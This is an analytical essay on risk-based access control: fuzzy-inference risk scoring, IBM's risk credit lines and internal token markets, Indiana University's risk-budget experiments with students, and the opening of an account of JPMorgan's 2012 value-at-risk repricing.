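Despite its name, Fuzzy Multi-Level Security does not use fuzzy inference, an established method of reasoning with vague categories. *Risk-based Access Control Systems Built on Fuzzy Inferences* (Ni, Bertino and Lobo, 2010) points this out and presents a system that uses it. The system gives each document a sensitivity score from 500 to 1,000. A document scoring 600 counts as half "unclassified" and half "classified", the next level up. Security officers write rules such as "if the user is unclassified and the document is secret, the risk is high". Software applies each rule to the extent that its conditions hold and combines the results into a risk score between 0 and 100. Officers may find it easier to write such rules than to choose values for k and mid.

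They still have to choose how the software combines partial truths, and the choice affects the score. With the same rules, a user and a document that both score 750 produce a risk of 38.6 under one standard method and 50 under another. Ni and colleagues prefer the first method, which multiplies the degrees to which a rule's conditions hold. They argue that it suits independent sources of information, such as the labels of the user and the document. If the scores were deducted from a risk budget, a budget large enough for 100 such accesses under the first method would cover only 77 under the second.

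A more practical problem is that precautions often come after access. Firefighters responding to an attack on a sensitive building might see the building's plans before they sign a non-disclosure agreement and undergo a background check. A malicious user can exploit the delay to collect many documents.

To limit the damage, Ni and colleagues give each user a quota of tokens. Each obligation that the user has not yet met ties up some tokens, and the system returns them once the user meets it. Suppose nobody has more than α tokens, each obligation ties up at least β, and no document is worth more than γ. A user can then have at most α/β accesses with unmet obligations, so

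maximum damage from one user at any time = αγ/β

With 100 tokens, a minimum of 5 per obligation and documents worth up to $10,000, the limit is 20 documents, or $200,000.

This formula doesn't include the probability of a leak, so nobody has to estimate how trustworthy each user is. But it limits the damage possible at any one moment, not the total over a year, so a spy who promptly signs every form can get the tokens back and start again. The proof also assumes that every risky access carries an obligation. If a document is wrongly classified as harmless and given no obligation, the limit doesn't cover it, much as IBM's credit line doesn't cover accesses below the soft boundary.

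Ni and colleagues also tested whether fuzzy inference was fast enough for an organisation with many users. With 200 risk factors and 3,000 rules, a desktop computer handled 1,600 requests in 14.37 seconds, about 9 milliseconds each. They generated the rules at random, so the experiment did not test the accuracy of the risk scores.

### "All access control policies and decisions are guesses"

In the worked example, a level-2 user who opens a level-3 document has a 50% chance of leaking it. That would be far too high for a real office, and it comes entirely from setting mid to 5. An obvious objection to IBM's method is that it makes invented numbers look precise.

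Cheng and colleagues reply that "All access control policies and decisions are guesses". Agrawal similarly argues that every access system contains a calculation of risk and benefit, even if nobody wrote it down. In the 2009 patent, Cheng and colleagues compare their estimates to those insurers use to set premiums.

The guesses matter a lot once a budget adds them up, as the worked example shows. If an officer changes mid from 5 to 7, riskier accesses still have higher probabilities than safer ones, as the researchers require, but the charge for the level-3 document falls from 499 to 118. A credit line of 5,000 then covers 42 documents instead of 10. Insurers can correct such errors as claims come in, but known leaks are too rare to show which setting is more accurate.

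IBM's method makes corrections easier by separating the temptation index from the probability, so officers can adjust the probability curve and keep the ranking of accesses. Cheng and Karger (2008), in *Risk Modulating Factors in Risk-Based Access Control for Information in a MANET*, a study of mobile wireless networks, recommend tuning the probabilities over time. They also mention research on learning policies from past decisions. *Mls security policy evolution with genetic programming* describes three small experiments of this kind, one on a clearance system with budgets. Such a program can learn how officials decide, but it will also copy their mistakes, and it can't learn from their decisions how often people leak information.

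Cheng and Karger also warn that it is sometimes better to be conservative and treat a factor as simply secure or insecure instead of putting it on a sliding scale. For example, their model sets the probability that a radio link is compromised to 1 if either end can't maintain a secure channel.

A document's classification is also uncertain. In *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, Clark, Tapiador and colleagues replace the single level with a probability distribution. Suppose an official thinks a document is equally likely to be level 2 or level 4. Those levels have values of 100 and 10,000, so the expected damage is 5,050. Labelling the document level 3, with a value of 1,000, would understate the expected damage by a factor of about five. Clark and colleagues also let the distribution change over time. The target of an air strike is far more sensitive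 an hour before the attack than an hour after, while the pilot's name may stay sensitive for much longer.

Uncertain labels might also help with documents that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving each document a small chance of belonging to a higher level. In the worked example, if a level-2 document has a 1% chance of being level 3, its risk for a level-2 user rises from 0.93 to about 5.9, and the charge rises from zero to 4.9. Reading 100 such documents uses about 490 units of risk credit, almost as much as reading one level-3 document. The method is crude because it charges someone who reads five unrelated documents the same amount per document as someone who is collecting documents that are dangerous together.

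Even with poor estimates, a credit line can limit how many exceptions each user gets and make users choose between them. For this, the charge for opening a level-3 document only has to be high enough that people don't open one casually. But an organisation that set its charges this way could not treat the sum of its credit lines as its expected annual loss.

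## IBM's internal market for risk tokens

An analyst who has used up a personal line of risk credit must wait, even if a colleague has plenty to spare. Molloy and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on IBM's credit lines, proposed letting employees buy and sell risk tokens. They treated risk as a scarce resource, like factory time, and looked for the allocation that would benefit the organisation most.

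In their design, security officers run a formula that sets each document's price in tokens, and trading sets the price of a token in "corporate dollars", an internal currency. Trading therefore determines who takes the risks, but doesn't change how risky each access is rated.

### From request to access

Suppose an analyst has 20 tokens and wants a paper copy of a report.

1. The analyst logs in and specifies the report and the form of access.
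2. The system estimates the risk, taking account of the analyst's past requests and behaviour. It issues a ticket stating the charge, say 50 tokens. An infinite charge amounts to a refusal.
3. The analyst can ask again for something safer. Reading the report on a screen might need only 10 tokens.
4. If only paper will do, the analyst bids for another 30 tokens on the market.
5. The analyst presents the ticket and 50 tokens to the document store. The store checks that the ticket is still valid and the charge hasn't changed, then releases the report. Nobody can use those tokens again.

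The system logs every trade and every access, so that auditors can look for odd behaviour.

If a token costs $20, the analyst must pay $600 for the 30 missing tokens and give up the $400 that the other 20 could have been sold for, so the paper copy is worth having only if it adds more than $1,000 to the value of the analyst's work. By contrast, an employee whose personal allowance expires at the end of the year might as well use any leftover tokens on documents of little value.

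The market is a double auction, as on a stock exchange. Buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an asking price.

### How many tokens to issue

The marginal benefit, MB, is the value to employees of one more token. The marginal damage, MD, is the expected harm from issuing that token. In the simplest version, every token represents the same harm c, so MD is constant. An organisation that distrusts its estimates, or worries about documents that are dangerous in combination, can set MD higher.

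Employees use the first tokens for their most valuable work, so MB falls as the supply grows. Each extra token is worth issuing until MB falls to MD, at a quantity called Q*. The organisation may also cap the total expected harm, at a level that corresponds to R* tokens. It issues the smaller of Q* and R*.

For example, let MB(Q) = 50 − Q/100 dollars and c = $10. Then Q* is 4,000 tokens. If the organisation will tolerate only $30,000 of expected harm, R* is 3,000. At that supply a token sells for $20, and the organisation gives up the gain on the last 1,000 tokens:

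∫ from 3,000 to 4,000 of (50 − x/100 − 10) dx = $5,000

Unlike a fixed allocation, this gives managers an estimate of what they lose by being cautious. They may still want the cap, because a very large loss could do disproportionate damage. Molloy and colleagues suggest that an organisation could also insure itself against that extra damage and issue more tokens.

Molloy and colleagues also propose using the market to determine an organisation's risk tolerance. But the market reveals only the $20 token price. The estimate of $10 of harm per token comes from the security officers, whom the model assumes to be honest. If the true figure is $40, the same 3,000 tokens cause $120,000 of expected harm in return for $105,000 of benefit, and the trading would look no different. They argue that a cap on tokens still limits damage when the risk calculations are wrong. The cap does fix the number of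 tokens, but nobody would know how much damage it allowed.

The model also includes fixed harm, FH, from dangers such as software bugs and break-ins that don't depend on anyone's access:

profit(Q) = ∫ from 0 to Q of [MB(x) − MD(x)] dx − FH

Molloy and colleagues conclude that if FH is large enough, it may be rational to prevent all access. This follows only if preventing access would also prevent the harm, because harm that would happen anyway has no bearing on how many tokens to issue.

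### Why a market might do better than managers

Managers could hand out tokens in advance, consider individual requests, or pass a total down the hierarchy. All three methods require them to know who will need access, and often they don't. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where staff used an emergency override for 17% of all accesses to patient records, because the ordinary rules had failed to anticipate what they would need.

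In a market, employees act on what they know about their own work, and nobody has to collect that knowledge centrally. Economists have proved that such a market allocates resources efficiently if it is perfectly competitive, meaning no single trader can influence the price. Molloy and colleagues accept that a risk market would fall short of this ideal because some employees might collude or spy, and they rely on pay to correct for this.

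They also point to internal markets for other goods. BP let its divisions trade allowances for carbon dioxide emissions. In experiments by Intel and MIT, plant managers and sales staff traded chip-making capacity, and allocation efficiency rose from 86.6% to 99% by the third round. These examples are encouraging, but leaks are harder to measure than emissions or chip production, because an organisation may never find out that a document has leaked.

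Another difficulty is that a bid reflects how much currency an employee has as well as how urgent the need is. Molloy and colleagues let employees run a negative balance, subject to periodic audits. This helps an employee who has an emergency and no currency, but it also means a spy can buy tokens on credit and leave before the audit.

### Five ways to pay employees

Whether employees trade in the organisation's interest depends on what they gain from it. Molloy and colleagues define an employee's market profit as the money received for tokens, minus the money spent on them, plus the value of the work done with the tokens used. An analyst who buys 50 tokens for $1,000 and uses them for work worth $1,400 makes a profit of $400. They consider five wage schemes, mostly adapted from earlier research on teams and supply chains:

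| Wage | Bonus added to salary | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Nothing connected with trading |
| Market | α × own profit | Using or selling tokens profitably |
| Cooperative | β × everyone's combined profit | Raising the organisation's total gain |
| Peer-relative | γ × (own profit − average profit of others in the same job) | Doing better than one's peers |
| Accurate-prediction | α × own profit − κ × (own profit − predicted profit)² | Making a profit and forecasting it correctly |

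Employees on a fixed wage have no financial reason to save risk or to sell spare tokens to someone with a better use for them.

A market wage with α = 10% gives the analyst a bonus of $40. It gives the same bonus to someone who only buys 100 tokens at $18 and resells them at $22. It would also be a poor way to pay the security officers, whose profit is their revenue from tokens minus the expected harm. In the example above, they would make $30,000 by issuing 3,000 tokens at $20, but $40,000 by issuing 2,000 at $30.

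The cooperative wage removes both problems. When everyone's profits are added up, the price of a token cancels out because one person's payment is another's income, leaving the value of the work minus the expected harm. In a large organisation, however, the reward for any one decision is tiny. If 1,000 employees each receive 0.01% of the combined profit, the total cost is the same as with a 10% market wage, but the analyst who adds $400 gets 4 cents.

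With a peer-relative wage, employees can raise their bonus by making a colleague do worse, which conflicts with the system's goal of encouraging people to share.

The accurate-prediction wage requires employees to forecast their profit before the organisation issues the tokens. It is partly meant to expose spies, who buy risk but have no legitimate work to account for it. But it also penalises unexpected profit. Suppose the bonus is 10% (α) of profit minus 0.0001 (κ) times the square of the forecasting error. If the analyst correctly predicts a profit of $400, the bonus is $40. If an unexpected opportunity raises the profit to $2,400, the bonus becomes 240 − 0.0001 × 2,000² = −$160, so the analyst would have been better off ignoring the opportunity.

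This is a serious problem because unpredictable needs are the main reason to have a market. Agrawal argues that fixed, non-transferable allocations fall short because nobody can determine the benefits in advance. An honest employee who forecasts as well as possible still expects to lose κ times the variance of the profit, so the scheme pays people less for doing unpredictable work.

All the bonuses also require someone to put a monetary value on what employees achieved with the documents they read. A trader's results are easy to measure, but an intelligence analyst's are not. Salim and colleagues doubt that organisations can quantify such benefits in practice, and make the same criticism of an earlier model of their own. If employees valued their own work, they could earn a larger bonus by exaggerating. (An AI agent has no salary, so this part of the design would not carry over to it directly.)

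### Hoarders, colluders and spies

Someone could buy tokens just to stop others from using them. Molloy and colleagues point out that this fails if the organisation issues more tokens whenever demand rises, because the hoarder only increases Q*. But then the organisation has no fixed risk budget. If it keeps the cap at R*, hoarding works, and the defence is that it costs the hoarder money.

Hoarding tokens may cost little. Suppose a hoarder buys 500 of the 3,000 tokens in the example above, pushing the price from $20 towards $25. The hoarder spends about $11,000 and gets nothing in return. This reduces the hoarder's bonus by about $1,100 under a 10% market wage, and by about a dollar under the cooperative wage of 0.01%. A rival organisation could easily offer the hoarder more than the lost bonus.

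Another attacker might accumulate tokens to open one very damaging document or many ordinary ones. If the charges are accurate, the total harm from all accesses still can't exceed R*. Molloy and colleagues also suggest charging employees more as they buy or carry over more tokens. This would make stockpiling less useful to a thief, but it would also raise the charges for an honest employee saving up for a document with a high charge, and a group of thieves could avoid the increase by dividing the tokens among themselves.

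Trade makes this attack much more dangerous. In the earlier example of JASON's scheme, a spy's yearly allowance covered at most 2,000 documents on screen. If spies can buy tokens from colleagues, their only limit is the full 10 million. In an appendix about banks, Molloy and colleagues mention that an organisation could also cap the tokens charged to each employee. Such a cap seems essential. Setting it at 4,000 would let analysts double their allowance when they needed to, while limiting any one spy to less than 0.1% of the total.

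Employees could collude to fix prices, for example by agreeing not to bid against each other. The proposed defence is the peer-relative wage. If everyone in a job makes an extra $10 by colluding, nobody gains relative to the average, so nobody's bonus changes. But this defence works only if the whole peer group colludes. If three employees out of ten each make an extra $10, the average profit of each one's peers rises by only $2.22, so each still gains $7.78 relative to the others. Employees in different jobs can also collude without affecting each other's bonuses.

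The defences against hoarding and collusion also conflict. The first relies on paying employees more when their colleagues profit, and the second relies on paying them less. An organisation could combine the two, but each would weaken the other.

Spies are the hardest case for the five wage schemes. Molloy and colleagues represent an outside payment as an extra term, ε, in the employee's wage. An employee does better by staying honest if ε is small, but none of the schemes works if it is large. Changing α or κ can't fix this, because an employer can't take away more than the employee has, and a foreign government can pay more than that.

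Molloy and colleagues fall back on detection. If a spy buys tokens for documents that are useless for their job, there will be a large gap between their predicted and actual profit, which auditors can investigate. However, the organisation will notice the gap only when it compares the figures, which may be after the spy has taken the documents.

Detection also fails against a more careful spy. Molloy and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might lead employees to leak only documents they had a valid reason to read. Such a spy does real work with every document and makes a normal profit, so nothing in the accounts looks suspicious. The published version of the paper cites sources on Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the CIA and the FBI and had legitimate access to much of what they sold. The market's only real protection against people like them is a limit on how much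 any one person can read.

### The simulation

Molloy and colleagues tested the market in a simulation. Each employee had a list of documents to open in a fixed order, with the more valuable ones generally first. Opening a document brought its full benefit, but if the access led to a leak, the organisation suffered the full damage. The program determined in advance which accesses would cause a leak from their true risk, but based the charges on imperfect estimates of that risk.

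The simulated employees made random bids and offers, but never accepted a trade they expected to lose money on. Earlier experiments had found that even markets of such "zero-intelligence" traders reach nearly efficient allocations. Random traders can't respond to wage schemes, so the simulation tested the double auction but not the schemes. It also included no hoarders, colluders or spies, so the defences against them are supported only by argument.

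The first comparison was between the market and the Bell–LaPadula rule without need-to-know categories. The rule produced more benefit but far more harm. Its results also varied more and were more likely to end in a net loss, and it produced less benefit per unit of risk. When documents became very damaging, sharing stopped altogether under Bell–LaPadula but only slowed in the market.

However, the two systems operated at very different scales. The charts' axes extend to 2,500 units of benefit and 20,000 of harm for Bell–LaPadula, but only to 100 of each for the market. The market had a limit on risk and Bell–LaPadula had none, so much of the difference in harm may come from the limit rather than trading. The market's better return per unit of risk is only weak evidence for trading, because anyone who takes fewer risks can pick the best ones. A more informative test would have stopped access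 under Bell–LaPadula once the total risk reached the market's level.

A second comparison did isolate trading. Molloy and colleagues gave the same total, R*, to employees in several ways and measured how much of it they used:

- An ideal auction used 98–99%. In this auction, known as Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, everyone bids on every combination of tokens and a central authority computes the best allocation. Molloy and colleagues consider it impractical and used it only as a benchmark.
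- The double auction used about 92–95%.
- Fixed allocations used about 15%, whether employees received equal shares or more trustworthy employees received more.

The 15% is so low partly because employees in the simulation got stuck when they had too few tokens for the next document on their list. Suppose three employees have 100 tokens each, and their next documents need 250, 120 and 40 tokens. The first two can't open theirs. The third uses 40 tokens and has no use for the other 60, so the group uses 13% of its 300 tokens. If they can trade, the first employee buys 150 tokens from the others and opens the 250-token document, and the group uses 97%.

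Real employees who had too few tokens for a document would move on to the next. If the first two had documents further down their lists that needed 90 and 80 tokens, the group would use 70% without any trade. A manager could also collect unused tokens halfway through the year and hand them out again. Molloy and colleagues did not simulate requests to managers or allocation through the hierarchy, saying that both were impractical to simulate and already known from theory to be inefficient. Their simulation therefore leaves out the methods that most organisations would use. Agrawal, summarising the work in 2009, thought a market was unnecessary and a less efficient method might be easier to put into practice.

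The percentages also measure tokens used, not benefit gained. If employees open their most valuable documents first, 15% of the tokens could produce well over 15% of the benefit.

### How far to trust the results

The market worked well even when employees were bad at judging the value of documents. Molloy and colleagues gave each employee a competence score, C, between 0 and 1, and picked the employee's estimate of a document's benefit at random between C times the true value and the true value divided by C. An average competence of about 42% was enough for the market to achieve 90% of the ideal auction's benefit. An employee at that level might value a document worth $100 at anything from $42 to $238.

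The employees' errors were independent of one another, but people in the same office often make the same mistake. Molloy and colleagues cite experiments in which enough traders misread the situation for the price to settle at the wrong level.

The simulation tested errors in risk much less severely, because the estimated risk of an access was always within one standard deviation of the true risk. IBM's formula for the charge could easily be further off, since a modest change to one setting can cut a charge by three quarters. Such errors matter in a market even if they average out, because employees choose what to buy. Suppose 100 documents each have a benefit of $80 and an expected harm of $100, and the system estimates the harm at $50 for half of them and $150 for the rest. The average estimate is correct, but if tokens sell for the harm they represent, employees open only the 50 underpriced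 documents, and the organisation loses $20 on each.

Another assumption was that the benefit one employee gets from a document is unrelated to the benefit anyone else gets from that or any other document. This favours trade, which is most useful when one person's need rises as another's falls. In a crisis, everyone may want more access at once. The price of a token would then rise sharply, but few people would sell, and managers would still have to decide whether to issue more.

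Molloy and colleagues had no data on real leaks, so they invented the inputs. They drew risks, damages and benefits from log-normal distributions, in which most values are small and a few are very large. Varying the settings over many runs makes the results less likely to depend on one lucky choice, but it can't show whether any of the settings resembled a real organisation. A wide spread of benefits also tends to make trading look more valuable.

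Setting marginal damage low led to larger average gains but more variation and a greater chance of a net loss. In many runs with a value above 2, nobody bought any tokens and all access stopped. Refusing the riskiest accesses outright, as IBM's hard boundary does, removed the largest losses but did not guarantee a net gain.

Molloy and colleagues thought banks would be the best place to start, since they already measure financial risk and can easily observe profits. A bank would issue a fixed number of tokens and charge traders for the risk of each transaction. They argued that this would have limited losses like the $7.1 billion that Jérôme Kerviel's fraudulent trades cost Société Générale in 2007 and 2008. It might have, but only if the bank calculated the charge from accurate records, because a trader who can enter false transactions that appear to cancel a real risk can also reduce the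 charge for it.

### MarketNet and the benefit-and-risk model

Researchers at Columbia University had already designed MarketNet, a market to protect computer networks, in the late 1990s. Each part of a network sets prices for its own resources, such as storage and processing power, and users pay in a special currency. An attacker's budget limits the damage they can do, and unusual flows of currency can reveal an intrusion. Each part of the network can raise its prices when it detects a threat. IBM's market, in contrast, puts one cap on risk for the whole organisation.

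MarketNet also requires participants to earn their budgets by giving others access to their resources. Salim and colleagues consider this impractical inside an organisation. A nurse, for example, needs to read many patient records but has nothing comparable to sell.

Their own design has prices and personal budgets but doesn't depend on a token market. Employees pay a base price for access their job normally includes and a higher price for anything else. Because routine access also uses up the budget, the design limits how many records an employee can copy, unlike IBM's credit lines. Prices can still discourage employees from opening records unnecessarily, even if they can't sell their unspent budget.

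Zhang, Brodsky and Jajodia (2006), in *Toward Information Sharing*, measured risk differently. According to Molloy and colleagues, their model keeps separate accounts for different kinds of benefit and harm, such as money, intellectual property and human life. It permits a set of transactions only if the total benefit exceeds the total risk in every account. A hospital could not use financial savings to justify a data-sharing arrangement that endangered patients. The same set would have to include other arrangements whose benefits to patients outweighed the danger. With a single kind of token, the hospital would have to put a dollar value on patients' lives to compare the danger with the savings.

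The separate accounts make the model hard to run. The permitted set is mostly fixed. Users can spend "risk capital" to switch to another acceptable set, but Molloy and colleagues describe updating the set as computationally intractable. They add that the model doesn't guarantee a net gain from any particular sequence of accesses. The total for the whole set may be favourable, but employees might carry out only the transactions with most of the risk.

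## Indiana University's studies of risk budgets for employees

IBM's simulated traders made random bids, so they couldn't show how people respond to a risk budget. From 2008 to 2012, researchers at Indiana University, including Debin Liu, XiaoFeng Wang and L. Jean Camp, studied the risks that employees create for their employers. In their best-documented experiments, from 2009, students with a risk budget visited far fewer dangerous websites than students who saw only warnings.

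### Careless employees

The team first studied malicious employees. In *Game-theoretic modeling and analysis of insider threats*, Liu, Wang and Camp (2008) modelled a contest between a malicious employee and a system administrator who can't see everything the employee does. They applied the model to one real incident, calculating the employee's likely moves and the administrator's best responses. This work was theoretical, and the risk budget came a year later.

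The budget was meant for "inadvertent insiders", whom Liu, Wang and Camp define in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives* as inattentive, complacent or untrained people who need access to a system to do their jobs. Their example is an employee who wants a football screensaver and finds it on a site known for spyware. The employee sees a warning but has little reason to heed it, because the company would bear the cost of any damage. Camp (2009) argued in *Hardening the Network from the Friend Within* that the most dangerous person on a network may be the one who least intends harm, because outsiders can exploit that person's mistakes.

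### Risk points

Under the 2009 scheme, an employee receives a number of risk points for a task, and each risky action uses some of them. An employee who runs out before finishing faces a penalty, such as an audit, compulsory training or loss of access. One who finishes with points left gets a reward, which is larger if more points are left. For example, employees could save points from day to day and exchange them for a holiday, a bonus or a prize.

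The size of the budget depends on the job. Someone who monitors the company's reputation on social networks would get a large one, and someone in human resources with access to the payroll would get a very small one. The employer may also give less to people who tend to take risks.

Some of these penalties no longer deter an employee who has already incurred them. If the penalty for running out of budget is a day of compulsory training, an employee who has already run out loses nothing more by taking further risks. Loss of access doesn't have this problem, but it may also prevent the employee from working.

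Salim and colleagues object that the scheme charges people only for exceptional access, so it does not count misuse of ordinary permissions. IBM's credit lines had the same gap. Salim and colleagues also point out that the rewards and penalties come after the event, and that the scheme merely assumes they will influence people's decisions. The experiments provide some evidence on whether they do.

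### The screensaver experiments

Liu and colleagues recruited 40 undergraduates, most of them in their first year and none specialising in information security, and divided them randomly into two groups of 20. Each participant had to find five screensavers (an animal, a nature scene, a sport, space and a flower), each on a different website, and take a screenshot of each. The researchers chose this task because many screensaver sites contain malicious software and because they wanted a task in which security was not the participants' goal.

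A Firefox extension looked up each new site's rating from McAfee SiteAdvisor, a service that tests websites for spyware and viruses. If a participant clicked a link to a high-risk site, the extension showed a warning and the participant chose whether to continue.

The first group saw only this warning. Each participant in the second group also had a risk budget, and the warning showed how many points the visit would use. The software picked this charge at random, between 10 and 20 points. Participants who finished the task received $10 plus a bonus:

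bonus = $10 × (B − P) / B

Here B is the budget and P is the number of points used. In the researchers' example, 20 unused points earn $2, which implies a budget of 100. Anyone who ran out of points or failed to finish received nothing.

| | Warning only | Warning and risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 |
| Warnings shown | 104 | 106 |
| Continued to the risky site | 81 (78%) | 11 (10%) |
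| Turned back | 23 (22%) | 95 (90%) |
| Average time for the task | 5 min 45 s | 6 min |

Nobody in the second group ran out of points. In the first group, four participants each visited more than seven risky sites, which would have used up a budget of the same size.

Liu and colleagues report no significance test, and the decisions aren't independent because each participant made several. The four most frequent risk-takers made at least 32 of the first group's 81 risky visits. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the groups.

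It is harder to tell which part of the scheme caused the difference. The second group saw a charge, could earn a bonus and could lose all their pay. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the first group earned. The second group stayed well below its limit. Participants who took risks paid an average of 16 points, so the whole group used at most about 176 of its 2,000 points, or 9%. Participants were probably mainly avoiding the charge, since a 15-point visit reduced the bonus by $1.50. A third group with the same bonus but no limit would have helped settle this.

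The incentive was also very generous. If the second group had taken as many risks as the first, at 15 points each, they would have lost about $6 of bonus per person, but they lost less than $1. Being careful therefore earned each person about $5 for an extra 15 seconds of work, or roughly $1,200 an hour. No employer could pay that for routine caution, and the experiment didn't test a smaller bonus.

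Because the charges were random, a very dangerous site could carry a lower charge than a mildly dangerous one. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether accurate charges would lead people to take smaller risks.

Another problem with the bonus formula is that, in a company where budgets differ, it would give employees with larger budgets less reason to avoid risks. A 15-point visit would cost someone with 500 points 30 cents and someone with 50 points $3.

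### Would the employer keep paying?

Liu and colleagues also used game theory to examine whether an employer would want to reward careful employees. In their game, an employee chooses to be careless or careful, and an administrator, acting for the employer, chooses whether to reward unused points.

Risk costs the employer P₁ if the employee is careless and a smaller amount, P₂, if the employee is careful. The reward is R₁ for a careless employee and a much larger R₂ for a careful one. Being careful costs the employee some effort, C. Each cell gives the employer's payoff first and the employee's second:

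| | Careless | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | −P₁, 0 | −P₂, −C |
| Reward | −P₁ − R₁, R₁ | −P₂ − R₂, R₂ − C |

If the employer pays rewards, the employee does better by being careful when

R₂ − C > R₁

In other words, the extra reward must be worth more than the extra effort. In the experiment, the extra reward was about $5 and the effort was 15 seconds, so the condition held easily. The employer also gains, compared with paying no rewards to a careless employee, if the reward costs less than the harm it prevents (R₂ < P₁ − P₂).

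Suppose an employer loses $50 if an employee is careless and $10 if the employee is careful. Being careful takes effort that the employee values at $2, and the employer pays a reward of $9 for careful work and $1 for careless work. A careful employee then gains $7 after effort, and a careless one gains $1. The employer loses $19 with a careful employee, including the reward, compared with $50 if it pays no rewards and the employee is careless.

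However, once the employee has been careful, the employer can save $9 by refusing to pay. An employee who expects this will be careless, so the employer loses $50 and the employee gets nothing. These choices are the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players would prefer careful work and rewards.

Liu and colleagues argue that repetition solves the problem, because an employer who breaks the promise can expect the employee to be careless next time. In the example, breaking the promise saves the employer $9 once but costs $31 in every later round if the employee never trusts the employer again. Keeping it is worthwhile if each round has at least a 22.5% chance of being followed by another. A binding contract could have the same effect.

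This analysis is theoretical, and the experiment tested only how participants responded to a reward they had good reason to expect. The model also leaves out the penalty, because Liu and colleagues assume that nobody would choose to run out of points. It therefore gives a condition for the bonus but no guidance on the size of the budget. *Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* (2011) notes that earlier research had focused on how to build budgets into access control and neglected how much to allocate. It offers a theoretical answer for organisations with self-interested employees and costly audits.

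### Risks worth taking

Participants in the screensaver task didn't need to take risks, because safe sites offered screensavers too. The model similarly assumes that carelessness never benefits the employer. The 2009 study therefore supports the claim that a budget can reduce needless risk, but it didn't test whether a budget deters legitimate work.

Reducing employees' bonuses for risky downloads could discourage downloads that would benefit the company. Suppose an employee could download a file worth $200 to the company from a site where the expected loss is $20. The company would gain $180 on average. But if the download reduces the employee's bonus by $1.50 and brings no personal benefit, the employee has a reason to skip it.

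Liu, Li and colleagues later made this criticism themselves in *Beyond Risk-Based Access Control* (2012), observing that risk-based schemes discourage people from seeking risky access that they need. They proposed incentives based on contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to motivate people whose effort is hard to observe. Unlike IBM's credit lines, their method does not require an accurate estimate of the risk of each access.

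The related article *Security Risk Management Using Incentives* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes separate mechanisms for limiting total risk and for encouraging people to reduce unnecessary risk. The 2009 scheme used the same points for both. With separate mechanisms, the employer could let the employee download the file and base the bonus on precautions, such as opening it on an isolated computer.

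According to Liu and colleagues, an employee's best strategy under the new incentives is to take the precautions that minimise the organisation's risk. They derived this result mathematically and report that studies with human participants confirmed it. Those studies support the new incentives, but they don't show that paying people for unused points is safe for an organisation that needs its employees to take some risks.

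The team also published an article in 2010 on using budget-based access control to manage risks from insiders, listed in IU IoT House's *Publications about 'Insider Threat'*. In 2009, Liu and colleagues had listed combining risk budgets with existing access controls as future work.

### Spending points before they expire

The screensaver experiment couldn't show whether people rush to use points that are about to expire, because each unused point was worth 10 cents and participants did the task only once. They left most of their points unspent, but this is weak evidence of how people would spend a yearly budget without a bonus.

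Salim and colleagues' budgets expire at the end of each period, and users can't transfer them. The researchers asked whether some people would go on a "spending spree" before the budgets expired, and whether others would avoid access they needed for fear of running short later. They left both questions for future experiments.

In January, an employee might skip a useful but risky website because the points could be needed later in the year. If the same employee has 60 points left on the last day of December, they can make four 15-point visits without losing anything. The employee would stay within the yearly limit but would have wasted part of it on visits of little value.

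Each obvious remedy has a drawback:

- **Paying for unused points** removes the reason to waste them, but discourages worthwhile risks all year.
- **Carrying points over** lets people build up a stockpile. Someone who saves half of a 100-point monthly budget has 600 points after a year, and could use them all in a day.
- **Shorter periods** leave fewer points to waste, but make it more likely that someone runs out in a busy week.

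Letting employees sell leftover points to coworkers, as in IBM's market, would also give the points a value. Salim and colleagues suggest that administrators compare each person's remaining budget with the time left and look for sudden changes. They intended this to detect misuse, but it would also reveal a rush to use up points in December.

### From students to employees

The screensaver experiments are good evidence for the narrow claim that most people will heed a security warning if ignoring it costs them a noticeable amount of money and a safe alternative is easy to find. Camp called the team's results "remarkable" but also described the experiments as "initial".

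Employees may respond differently, in ways that a six-minute task could not show. They have deadlines, and a manager may care more about finished work than about unused points. Over several months, employees might stop noticing the charges, as people do with frequent approval requests. They might also avoid the charges by doing risky work on a personal phone, which would reduce the recorded risk but not the actual risk.

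A workplace trial could give some teams warnings alone, others warnings with charges, and others charges with a limit. It would need to run for several budget periods and measure how much useful work people completed and how many risks they took. Liu and colleagues planned to study the scheme beyond web browsing, but they later worked with Li on a different kind of incentive.

No independent team appears to have repeated the screensaver experiments. The human studies reported in 2011 and 2012 came from largely the same researchers and tested the newer incentives instead. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) ran experiments on security decisions with money at stake, using a system that worked like a bank account and required participants to log in regularly. They did not test risk budgets, but a similar system could show how people use their points over several weeks, including the last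 days before the points expire.

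## JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012: a risk limit that was repriced

Unlike the students in the Indiana experiments, who could avoid a charge but not change it, traders at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had some influence over how their risk was measured. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office broke its limit on value-at-risk. The bank then adopted a new value-at-risk calculation that halved the figure. The office kept trading and had lost $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

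The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which drew on the bank's emails and recorded phone calls. The title refers to the "London Whale", the market's nickname for one of the traders. Two months earlier, the bank had published an inquiry by its own Management Task Force. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, pointed out that the Task Force reached the same conclusions about Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, as Dimon himself had. The Task Force is more convincing on the value-at-risk model, where its findings embarrassed the bank.

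### How a trading desk's limit works

A bank can't easily approve every trade, so it limits the value-at-risk of each desk (a group of traders dealing in related assets) and lets the desk choose trades within that limit. JPMorgan's limits used one-day value-at-risk at 95% probability, so a desk with a limit of $95 million should lose more than that on at most about one day in twenty.

Unlike a budget of risk points, this limit applies to the positions a desk holds now. A desk that sells a risky position frees up room under the limit, so it has no leftover allowance to use up in December. But a desk could lose $50 million every day for a month without breaking the limit, so banks also set limits on accumulated losses.

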